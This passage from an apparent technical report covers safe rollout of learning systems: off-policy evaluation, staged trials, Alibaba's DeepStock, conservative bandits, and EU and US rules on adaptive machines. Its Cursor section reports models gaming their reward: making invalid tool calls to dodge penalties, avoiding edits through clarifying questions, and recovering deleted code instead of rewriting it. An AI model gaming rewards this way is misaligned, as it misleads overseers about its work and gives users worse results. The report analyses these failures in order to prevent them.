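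Suppose the old system tossed a coin each week between ordering 100 units and 150, and the new policy always orders 150. The ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 in weeks when the old system ordered 150 and zero in the others. This works well for a single decision, because half the records count double and the rest drop out. Over ten decisions, only one history in 1,024 has all ten orders at 150, and its weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With 10,000 products, about ten histories would determine the whole estimate, and chance variation in the number of such histories would alone typically cause an error of about a third. Over 26 weeks, there would probably be no matching histories, and the estimate would be zero.

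Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. If no single ratio is larger than C, the error is at most roughly

V × √(Cᴴ / n × log(1/δ))

where V is the largest possible return, n is the number of records and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. A new policy that differs only slightly from the old one escapes the curse. If C is 1.1, for example, the weight after ten decisions is at most 2.6. But a retailer usually wants a new policy because it orders differently.

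Many purchasing systems also follow fixed rules and never choose at random. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that the weight is then zero whenever the new policy chooses a different action from the recorded one, and that old records mislead if the process has changed since. Refined versions of the method reduce the variance in some cases, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that two popular ones don't always do so.

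Replay is therefore the better tool for purchasing when purchasing decisions don't affect demand. Importance weighting suits one-off choices, such as which of two suppliers to use for an order, if the retailer has deliberately varied its choices and each one has little effect on later choices.

### Running beside the current system

In the next stage, the new policy receives live data every week and calculates its orders, but the program stores them instead of placing them. Engineers can check whether the data arrive on time and in the right units, and whether the policy's total bill is plausible. The invented policy that ordered 2.5 times too much would fail this check in its first week, before the company spent any money on its orders.

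The weakness of this stage is that the new policy's proposed orders don't affect the stock it has to work with later. Suppose the current system tops up stock, including outstanding deliveries, to 700 units, and the new policy would top it up to 800. Customers buy 100 units a week, so both start each week from 600. The current system orders 100 and the new policy proposes 200. The extra 100 units never arrive, so the new policy proposes 200 again every week. If it were in control, it would order 200 once and then 100 a week.

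Engineers can correct for this by keeping a second, calculated stock record for the new policy, as in the replay simulator, and updating it with live demand. This accounts for the consequences the simulator can calculate, but not for suppliers' reactions.

### A small random share of products

A live trial is the first stage that can show whether the simulator was right. In *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that retailers should run more live experiments. They note that retailers mostly judge purchasing policies by simulation, although sales records don't show what customers wanted once the shelf was empty or what they did next.

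If the retailer with 10,000 items puts 5% of them under the new policy and the policy makes the same error as before, the surplus after six weeks costs $3.6 million instead of $72 million. The program should choose the items at random. If buyers pick the products that are doing worst, many will improve regardless of the policy, and if they pick the easiest ones, the results will be a poor guide to how the policy would handle the rest.

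If deliveries take six weeks, a 12-week trial yields only six weeks of results. Suppose each item earns about $800 a week with a standard deviation of $400, and the retailer compares 500 items on the new policy with 500 on the old. The difference in average weekly earnings per item then has a standard error of about $10. A 5% improvement ($40) would be easy to detect, but a 1% improvement ($8) would not. This calculation treats items and weeks as independent, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

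The rule for stopping a trial should differ from the rule for widening it. Buyers can stop the trial on an early warning, such as orders running at twice normal sales, because proof would come only after the goods arrive. The decision to widen should depend on the results at a date fixed in advance, because a team that checks every week and widens at the first good result will eventually get one by luck.

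Even 12 weeks is too short to see customers gradually leave. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (Qiu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber handles this problem for late food deliveries. Employing fewer couriers saves money immediately, but the loss of disappointed customers takes much longer to appear. Uber's system, Chronos LTV, compares what customers did after late and punctual orders, and weights each order by how unlikely its outcome was. A late order that had a 10% chance of being late counts ten times, and a punctual order with the same chance of being late counts about 1.1 times.

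Chronos weights one delay at a time, so the weights don't multiply as they do over a sequence of decisions. But it can estimate only the effect of a small change in the delay rate, and it assumes that delays are effectively random among similar orders. Uber keeps its real results confidential, so the published evidence comes from a simulated marketplace. A retailer could probably study empty shelves in much the same way.

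### Products that share a warehouse or a customer

A random trial can still give a wrong result if products affect each other. Suppose ten products share a warehouse with room for 1,000 units, and 120 customers want each product. The old policy stocks 90 units of each, and the new one would stock 110 if there were room.

| | Old policy's products | New policy's products | Total stock |
|---|---|---|---|
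| Old policy on all ten | 90 each | | 900 |
| Trial, five products on each | 90 each | 110 each | 1,000 |
| New policy on all ten | | 100 each | 1,000 |

In the trial, the new policy sells 20 more units per product than the old one. When the retailer releases it to all ten products, the warehouse fills up and the gain is only ten units per product. The trial measured the gain correctly, but the new policy was using warehouse space that the old policy left free.

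Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of trial tends to overstate the gain when the two policies differ mainly in how much demand they predict on average. Switching all products back and forth between the policies from period to period instead tends to understate the gain, because each policy starts with stock that the other ordered. Their model leaves out delivery delays, which would presumably make the understatement worse.

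If the policies differ mainly in the spread of their forecast errors, the alternating trial typically overstates the gain, while the trial that divides products is nearly unbiased when there are many products. Randomising both products and periods is less biased than dividing products when the forecasts differ mainly in their average, but more biased when they differ mainly in spread. Engineers should therefore find out how the two policies' forecasts differ before choosing a design. If the difference is in the average, running both the alternating trial and the trial that divides products would give rough lower and upper figures for the gain.

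Customers also link products by substituting one for another. If the red kettle is on the old policy and sold out, a shopper may buy the blue one, which is on the new policy. The trial then overstates the new policy's benefit, because it counts one more sale for the new policy and one fewer for the old, although the shop sold one kettle either way. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) describes the same problem in experiments on marketplace search results. Assigning all kettles to the same policy avoids it but leaves far fewer units to randomise. That study's example would have roughly 200 groups, compared with 20,000 units under the design it proposes.

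### Widening, and keeping a way back

Each increase in the policy's share of products can reveal problems that did not appear at the smaller share. A policy that orders too early in the week has no effect on the loading docks at 5% of products but may block them at 50%. The retailer should therefore increase the share in steps and wait at least one full delivery cycle between them. It should also leave a small random group of products on the old system for as long as it can, so that it has something to compare the new policy with when demand changes.

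The retailer also has to maintain the old system, because it is the fallback policy. It will fail if its forecasts are a year out of date or the people who understood it have left. The retailer can test it by letting it order a few products again for a month. The test should run while stock is high, because the old system will then have to work with quantities it would never have ordered. Spending caps still apply at every stage, since switching back doesn't cancel deliveries already on their way.

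### DeepStock at Alibaba

Alibaba followed several of these stages when it released DeepStock. The company manages stock for over 100,000 products on Tmall, its online shopping platform, across about 20 main warehouses, or more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

The main idea of *DeepStock* is to change what the neural network outputs. In an ordinary set-up the network outputs an order. In DeepStock it outputs a target for total stock, and a simple formula turns that into an order:

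order = max(target − stock on hand and on its way, 0)

The network can set a target stock level, with each order bringing the stock on hand and on order up to that target. This is the base-stock rule from classical inventory theory, except that the network sets the target from the latest information. Errors cost much less this way than when the network chooses order sizes directly. Suppose deliveries take six weeks, customers buy 100 units a week, and the right target is 700 units. A network that places orders 2.5 times the right size adds 150 surplus units every week. A network that sets a steady target 2.5 times the right level, at 1,750 units, creates a single surplus of 1,050 units and then orders only what customers buy. The first network's surplus exceeds that after seven weeks and keeps growing.

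The formula doesn't restrict what the policy can do, because the network also receives the stock level as an input. If the best order is 300 units when 700 are already in stock, the network can learn to output a target of 1,000. The formula makes sensible behaviour the easiest to learn but doesn't guarantee it, because a badly trained network could use the same input to raise its target whenever stock rises. The retailer therefore still needs a cap.

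A second formula bases the order on recent and forecast demand, so that higher demand leads to larger orders. Alibaba combined the two. In the test on later records, running an algorithm that learns value estimates without the formulas raised the share of days that products were out of stock by 10.1 percentage points and kept each unit in stock 6.1 days longer. More tuning might have narrowed the gap. Each version got ten training runs of about 24 hours each.

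Alibaba reports two measures. The stockout rate is the share of days that end with no stock, and the turnover time is average stock divided by average daily sales, or roughly how long a unit stays in stock.

| Date | Products | Compared with | Stockout rate | Turnover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of international products | The other 90%, before and after | Down 0.83% | Down 9.53 days |
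| April 2025 | All international products | Simulation of the old system | No clear change | Down 1 day |
| April 2025 | 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the old system | No clear change | Down 2 days |
| July–August 2025 | International products | Same months of 2024 | Not noticeably worse | Down 20% |

By October 2025, the policy controlled every combination of product and warehouse that Alibaba manages on Tmall.

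The July 2024 figures come from a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in the other products from the change in the pilot products. This removes any influence that was equal for both groups, such as a quiet month for sales, but not the effect of how Alibaba chose the pilot products. It picked products with stock problems and plenty of room for improvement, and products at their worst tend to recover regardless of who orders the stock. The 9.53-day figure therefore combines the policy's effect with ordinary recovery, and is weak evidence of how the policy would affect typical products.

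The April comparison covers nearly everything, but it compares the new policy's real results with simulated results for the old system. Alibaba made the simulation more reliable by using the actual delivery times and ordering dates. Still, if the simulator overstated the old system's turnover time by a day, that error would account for the entire international gain. Simulating the new policy for the same month and comparing the result with the real outcome would have shown how large such errors are. The domestic gain is more convincing because it is larger, reaching four days for the best-selling products. *DeepStock* acknowledges that part of the difference came from a weaker old system for domestic products.

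The 2025 summer figure is a comparison between two years. Alibaba chose July and August because they have no major promotions, but the product range, suppliers and customers may all have changed in a year. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the policy caused a 20% improvement, though it is reasonable evidence that nothing went badly wrong through several retrainings.

Together, the results make a modest benefit likely. Alibaba estimates that the April release reduced stock by 350 million yuan out of about 5 billion, which would save 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. Amazon's field trials are better evidence of cause and effect because they assigned products at random, but they covered far fewer products. *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* reports a field experiment at the retailer JD.com in which a neural network lowered both holding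 and stockout costs. The network learned to copy the orders that would have been best in hindsight, so the experiment supports using neural networks in purchasing more than it supports reinforcement learning.

### Every retraining is a new release

Alibaba aims to retrain its policy every month and a half on the latest 90 days of records. Each retraining produces a new policy that nobody has tested in use, even if the last version did well. *DeepStock* notes that training results vary with the random starting point, and that value-learning algorithms are highly sensitive to their settings. If each new version had a 2% chance of a serious fault, a retailer that retrained nine times a year would have about a 17% chance of at least one faulty version that year.

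The short window can also leave out seasonal demand. A policy retrained in early November on records from August to October has no recent example of Christmas. Even if its inputs indicate that a holiday is coming, it may not have learned how much more to order.

Retailers can't repeat a six-month release for every version, but they can keep the most informative parts. Engineers can replay a fixed set of difficult past weeks, including last December, and compare the new version's orders with the previous version's. Buyers should then review the largest differences. The new version can control a random share of products for a few weeks while the previous version controls the rest.

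That last step depends on delivery times. In Alibaba's test data, deliveries usually take five or seven days, so a three-week trial can show real results. If deliveries took six weeks and the retailer retrained every six weeks, it would replace each version before that version's first order arrived, so it should retrain less often.

### Exploring within a loss limit

Staged release treats the policy as finished while it is on trial. A retailer may also want a system that keeps trying alternatives on real customers, with a limit on what the experiments can cost. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, worked out such a limit for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. Their rule is that at every point in time

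total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × what the baseline would have earned

The baseline is the existing way of doing things, and α is the share of its earnings that the company is willing to risk.

Suppose the baseline earns $1,000 a week and α is 0.1, so the total must average at least $900 a week. Each week on the baseline adds $100 to a budget for experiments. The algorithm has no data on a new option at first, so it uses the model's worst case, which is earning zero. A week at zero would use $900 of the budget, so the algorithm runs the baseline for nine weeks before it tries the new option once. If the option does earn nothing, the total after ten weeks is $9,000, exactly 90% of the $10,000 the baseline would have earned.

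If the option earns more, the algorithm raises its cautious estimate as results accumulate. Once that estimate reaches, say, $950 a week, each use adds $50 to the budget, so the algorithm can keep using the option indefinitely. An option that earns less than $900 keeps using up the budget, and the algorithm returns to the baseline whenever the budget is too low for another try.

Wu and colleagues prove that the simpler plan of saving up the whole budget before exploring freely multiplies the reward lost to learning by a factor that grows as α shrinks. With their method, the limit adds a fixed amount to the loss, and they prove that some added loss of this kind is unavoidable.

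Later work relaxes the assumptions. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) allows the best option to depend on circumstances, such as the season. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) deals with a baseline whose earnings are uncertain. Suppose the new option earns between $900 and $1,100 and the baseline between $950 and $1,150, mainly because nobody knows next month's demand. Comparing the new option's worst case with the baseline's best case gives a possible loss of $250. But high demand would raise the earnings of both, so the true difference may be near $50. Cheng's method estimates the difference directly, and in experiments it returned to the baseline much less often.

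*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) uses records from a safe policy to decide how far an untested policy may depart from it, given a stated tolerance for risk. The experiments covered question answering and biomolecular design, not purchasing.

Purchasing doesn't fit the bandit model well, because the model doesn't track stock carried over from earlier orders. In a bandit model, each reward arrives before the next choice, and one choice doesn't affect the next. If deliveries take six weeks, losses wouldn't appear in the sales figures until weeks of bad orders were already on their way. A retailer that wants a loss limit should count each order against it on the day the order is placed, valuing the stock at the price it would fetch if customers didn't want it. The retailer would also have to allow for negative rewards, since a bad order can lose money.

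### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, has gone further than most in learning from customers. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes the training of Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is

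0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

The training method needs results from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can train the next. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss fewer.

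*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's model for editing code and running commands. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. It can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

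Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Similarly, if engineers removed from the training data all orders that suppliers rejected, a purchasing policy might learn to place impossible orders for products likely to lose money.

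Another exploit was harder to see. Part of Composer's reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are often useful, so no single one looked wrong. Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, so Cursor changed the reward.

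Jackson and colleagues argue that a model will find it harder to exploit its reward with real users than in a simulator, because people who want their work done will object. This is true only if the objections affect the reward or somebody is watching for them. In both cases the reward had a gap, and users received worse behaviour until staff closed it. Training away from users has the same problem, but doesn't expose users to the resulting behaviour. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that on artificial training tasks, a later model recovered deleted code from leftover files instead of rewriting the code as intended.

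Cursor can work at this speed partly because its users respond within an hour and can undo most bad edits. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as their agents take on longer tasks. For a purchasing policy, feedback is already rare. If deliveries took six weeks, a retailer that released a new version every five hours would have put about 200 versions in control before the first version's orders arrived.

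## What law and safety standards require of systems that keep learning

Product safety law mostly assumes that a machine can be assessed before its first use and will then stay the same. This holds for a policy that is frozen before use, but a policy that keeps learning may differ in June from the version assessed in January. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which accompanied its proposal for new machinery rules, raised the concern that manufacturers may be unable to assess the risks of machine learning fully before a product goes on sale.

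The resulting law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act covers AI systems more generally. In July 2026 the EU amended both laws through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

### Frozen or still changing

The AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because it says "may", a frozen policy counts too. The Act adds a few duties for high-risk systems that keep learning in use.

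The EU Machinery Regulation has special rules for "self-evolving behaviour" but doesn't define it. Intertek (2025) interprets the term as covering neural networks that finished training before sale, because their behaviour came from learning. Intertek is a testing company that sells AI assurance services, so it has an interest in this broad reading. But the Regulation's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, exclude software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the rules on independent assessment if it only carries out programmed functions. It's unclear whether this exclusion covers a network frozen after training, which can no longer learn but whose behaviour nobody programmed directly.

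Official guidance may help manufacturers decide whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had released four chapters by November 2026, but its editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI-supported safety functions. The guide won't be legally binding. For now, a cautious manufacturer would treat a frozen network as self-evolving if people's safety depends on it.

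### What a learning machine may not change

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It binds manufacturers, including a factory that builds a machine for its own use. It exempts machines specially designed and built for research and temporary use in laboratories, though a standard robot arm that a university buys and trains may not be exempt.

A self-evolving machine's control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. The European Union explicitly applies this restriction to the learning phase. SafeExplorer, the training method described earlier, enlarges the robot's safe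 region as it learns. Under these rules, the region could grow only within bounds the manufacturer had already assessed.

Software-based safety systems in a self-evolving machine must record data on their safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. The log of safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover five years. These rules don't require a factory to keep the learning policy's replay buffer, its rewards or a list of near misses.

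The Regulation also limits how far a manufacturer can rely on a person watching the arm. An emergency stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them. Designers must take account of the principle of avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A two-hour training session is hard to reconcile with that principle if the main protection against injury is someone watching throughout, ready to take over.

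### When an outside body has to assess the machine

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but an independent organisation called a notified body must take part if a self-evolving system performs a safety function. The notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each machine.

In one design for the memory card arm, a neural network learns where to push while a conventional controller caps the force and speed. Because the network performs no safety function, its learning doesn't trigger independent assessment. In another design, a neural network uses camera images to detect when a hand comes near and slows the arm. That is a safety function, so a notified body must assess the network. A learned supervisor such as UniIntervene would also need this assessment if the manufacturer relied on it to protect people.

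A change to a machine after sale may require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". This is a change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine.

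Retraining the arm to seat cards more gently would not meet this test. Retraining it to swing heavy parts across the bench probably would, if the factory had to add a light curtain wired into the safety controls. Manufacturers' original risk assessment has to include hazards they can foresee from the machine's intended evolution, so they can't avoid the issue by planning for everything.

### A robot learning near people

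The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings. Following a standard is voluntary under EU law. A manufacturer that follows one is legally presumed to comply only if the EU has published a reference to that standard, and only with the requirements the standard covers.

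The 2025 edition treats collaboration with people as a property of the application, not of the robot. An arm that is safe with a soft gripper may be dangerous when the gripper holds a sharp part. The standard's protective measures apply however a program chooses the arm's movements, even if the program is still learning.

One measure is to keep the arm far enough from people to stop in time. Leaving out margins for measurement error, the minimum distance is roughly

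S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the arm's speed, t_r is the system's reaction time, and t_s and d_s are the time and distance the arm needs to stop. Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The required distance is about 0.67 metres. If the policy learns to move the arm at 1 metre per second, the required distance nearly doubles to 1.31 metres. Engineers therefore have to calculate the distance from a speed limit that the safety controller enforces, because learning may change the policy's usual speed overnight.

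Where contact is possible, engineers limit force and pressure instead. The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a specification that the 2025 revision absorbed. It allows a steady force of 140 newtons on a hand, so the 50-newton cap from the earlier example would pass. But if the card's edge concentrates those 50 newtons on a tenth of a square centimetre, the pressure is 500 newtons per square centimetre, well above the roughly 200 to 300 allowed for hands. The engineers would have to lower the force, cover the edge or keep hands away.

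ISO 10218 also requires reliable safety functions. A common benchmark, performance level d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A neural network that makes ten safety decisions a second and gets one in a million wrong would make a mistake about every 28 hours. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmark mainly concerns equipment failures and not every wrong decision is dangerous. Still, they show why a classifier with high test accuracy may be far too unreliable to protect people.

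Specific guidance on machine learning is limited. IBF Solutions describes ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 technical report, as a first attempt to cover the subject, and says the report's contents also appear in the draft of a new EN ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risk assessment.

### Which uses are high-risk

The AI Act's main safety duties apply only to high-risk systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Ordinary stock purchasing is not on the list, even if a mistake could cost $72 million. If the retailer's system also assigned tasks to warehouse workers based on their individual behaviour, that part would probably count as a high-risk employment use.

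An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside assessment of that product. The July amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI systems that only improve performance or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
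| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat these delays as a general pause. High-risk systems put on the market before the rules apply to them are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union doesn't specify whether continued learning alone counts as such a change, so a company shouldn't assume that a system it retrains every month will stay exempt.

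### What the AI Act asks of a system that learns in use

The amendment did not change the Act's core provisions on oversight and continued learning. Article 14 requires designers to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

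Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, if a hiring system that learns from employees' performance wrongly rejects applicants from one college, it never collects evidence that they would have done well, so it keeps rejecting them. A purchasing policy can fall into a similar loop when empty shelves hide demand, but Article 15 does not require the retailer to correct it.

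Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. For example, the provider of a hiring system could document that it will retrain the model monthly on the same kinds of data and keep its accuracy within a stated range. Adding video interviews would fall outside that plan and might require a new assessment.

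Article 60 allows providers to test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on sale, normally for up to six months, with one possible extension of the same length. The provider needs an approved plan, qualified overseers and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

### Machinery after the July 2026 amendment

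These provisions no longer apply directly to machinery, because the Digital Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. This leaves product-specific law to set most of the requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The change postpones AI-specific duties for machinery but does not abolish them. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including human oversight and feedback loops. It must also cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It does not have to carry over Article 43's rule on planned changes, so the Machinery Regulation's own definition of substantial modification remains important.

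A new Article 60a governs testing high-risk AI machinery in real conditions. Member states may allow such tests, but they must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The framework must include many of Article 60's safeguards, such as qualified oversight and the six-month limit. It doesn't have to require that decisions be reversible, which is understandable because a robot's collision with a person can't be reversed.

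### A mandatory limit before each order

One legal limit on automated securities orders is the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have checks that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, are clearly the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker chooses the limits, but it must keep the checks under its direct control, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year.

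The first enforcement case under the rule concerned Knight Capital, a large American broker. On 1 August 2012, its software, which was not a learning system, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. A technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the update reactivated an old function that no longer stopped sending orders when a customer's order was complete.

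According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected the limit to any automatic control. The positions reached more than $6 billion. Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse because those servers began running the old function too. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

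An automatic limit on total exposure would have worked in this case even if nobody knew what was causing the orders. Although the case provides no evidence about reinforcement learning, a cap on a purchasing policy would work in the same way, whether a bad order came from exploration, forgetting or a software fault. The failed repair is also a reason to rehearse returning to the old system before an emergency.

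### What the law leaves to the operator

| | Robot arm in an EU factory | Retailer's purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Machinery Regulation from January 2027 | A few general AI Act duties, such as supporting staff's understanding of AI |
| Limits on actions | Must stay within its defined task and movement space | None specific to AI |
| Records | Safety decisions and safety software versions | None specific to AI |
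| Independent assessment | If a learned system performs a safety function | No |
| Operator's choice | Exploration, acceptable breakage, when to retrain | Spending caps, fallback policy, staged release, when to retrain |

The rules for the robot arm focus on injury. The Machinery Regulation is also meant to protect property where appropriate, but its safety annex defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. It is therefore mostly up to the factory how many motherboards the arm may crack while it learns. The factory also decides whether to train in a simulator first and whether to record near misses, as long as it keeps people safe. National worker protection rules may add duties.

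The retailer has far more freedom. The market access rule doesn't apply to orders for retail goods, and the AI Act doesn't require a spending cap, a fallback policy or a trial on a small share of products. A retailer could voluntarily adopt a spending cap as strict as the broker's, but it could also legally let a policy retrained overnight place orders for all 10,000 items the next morning without a cap.
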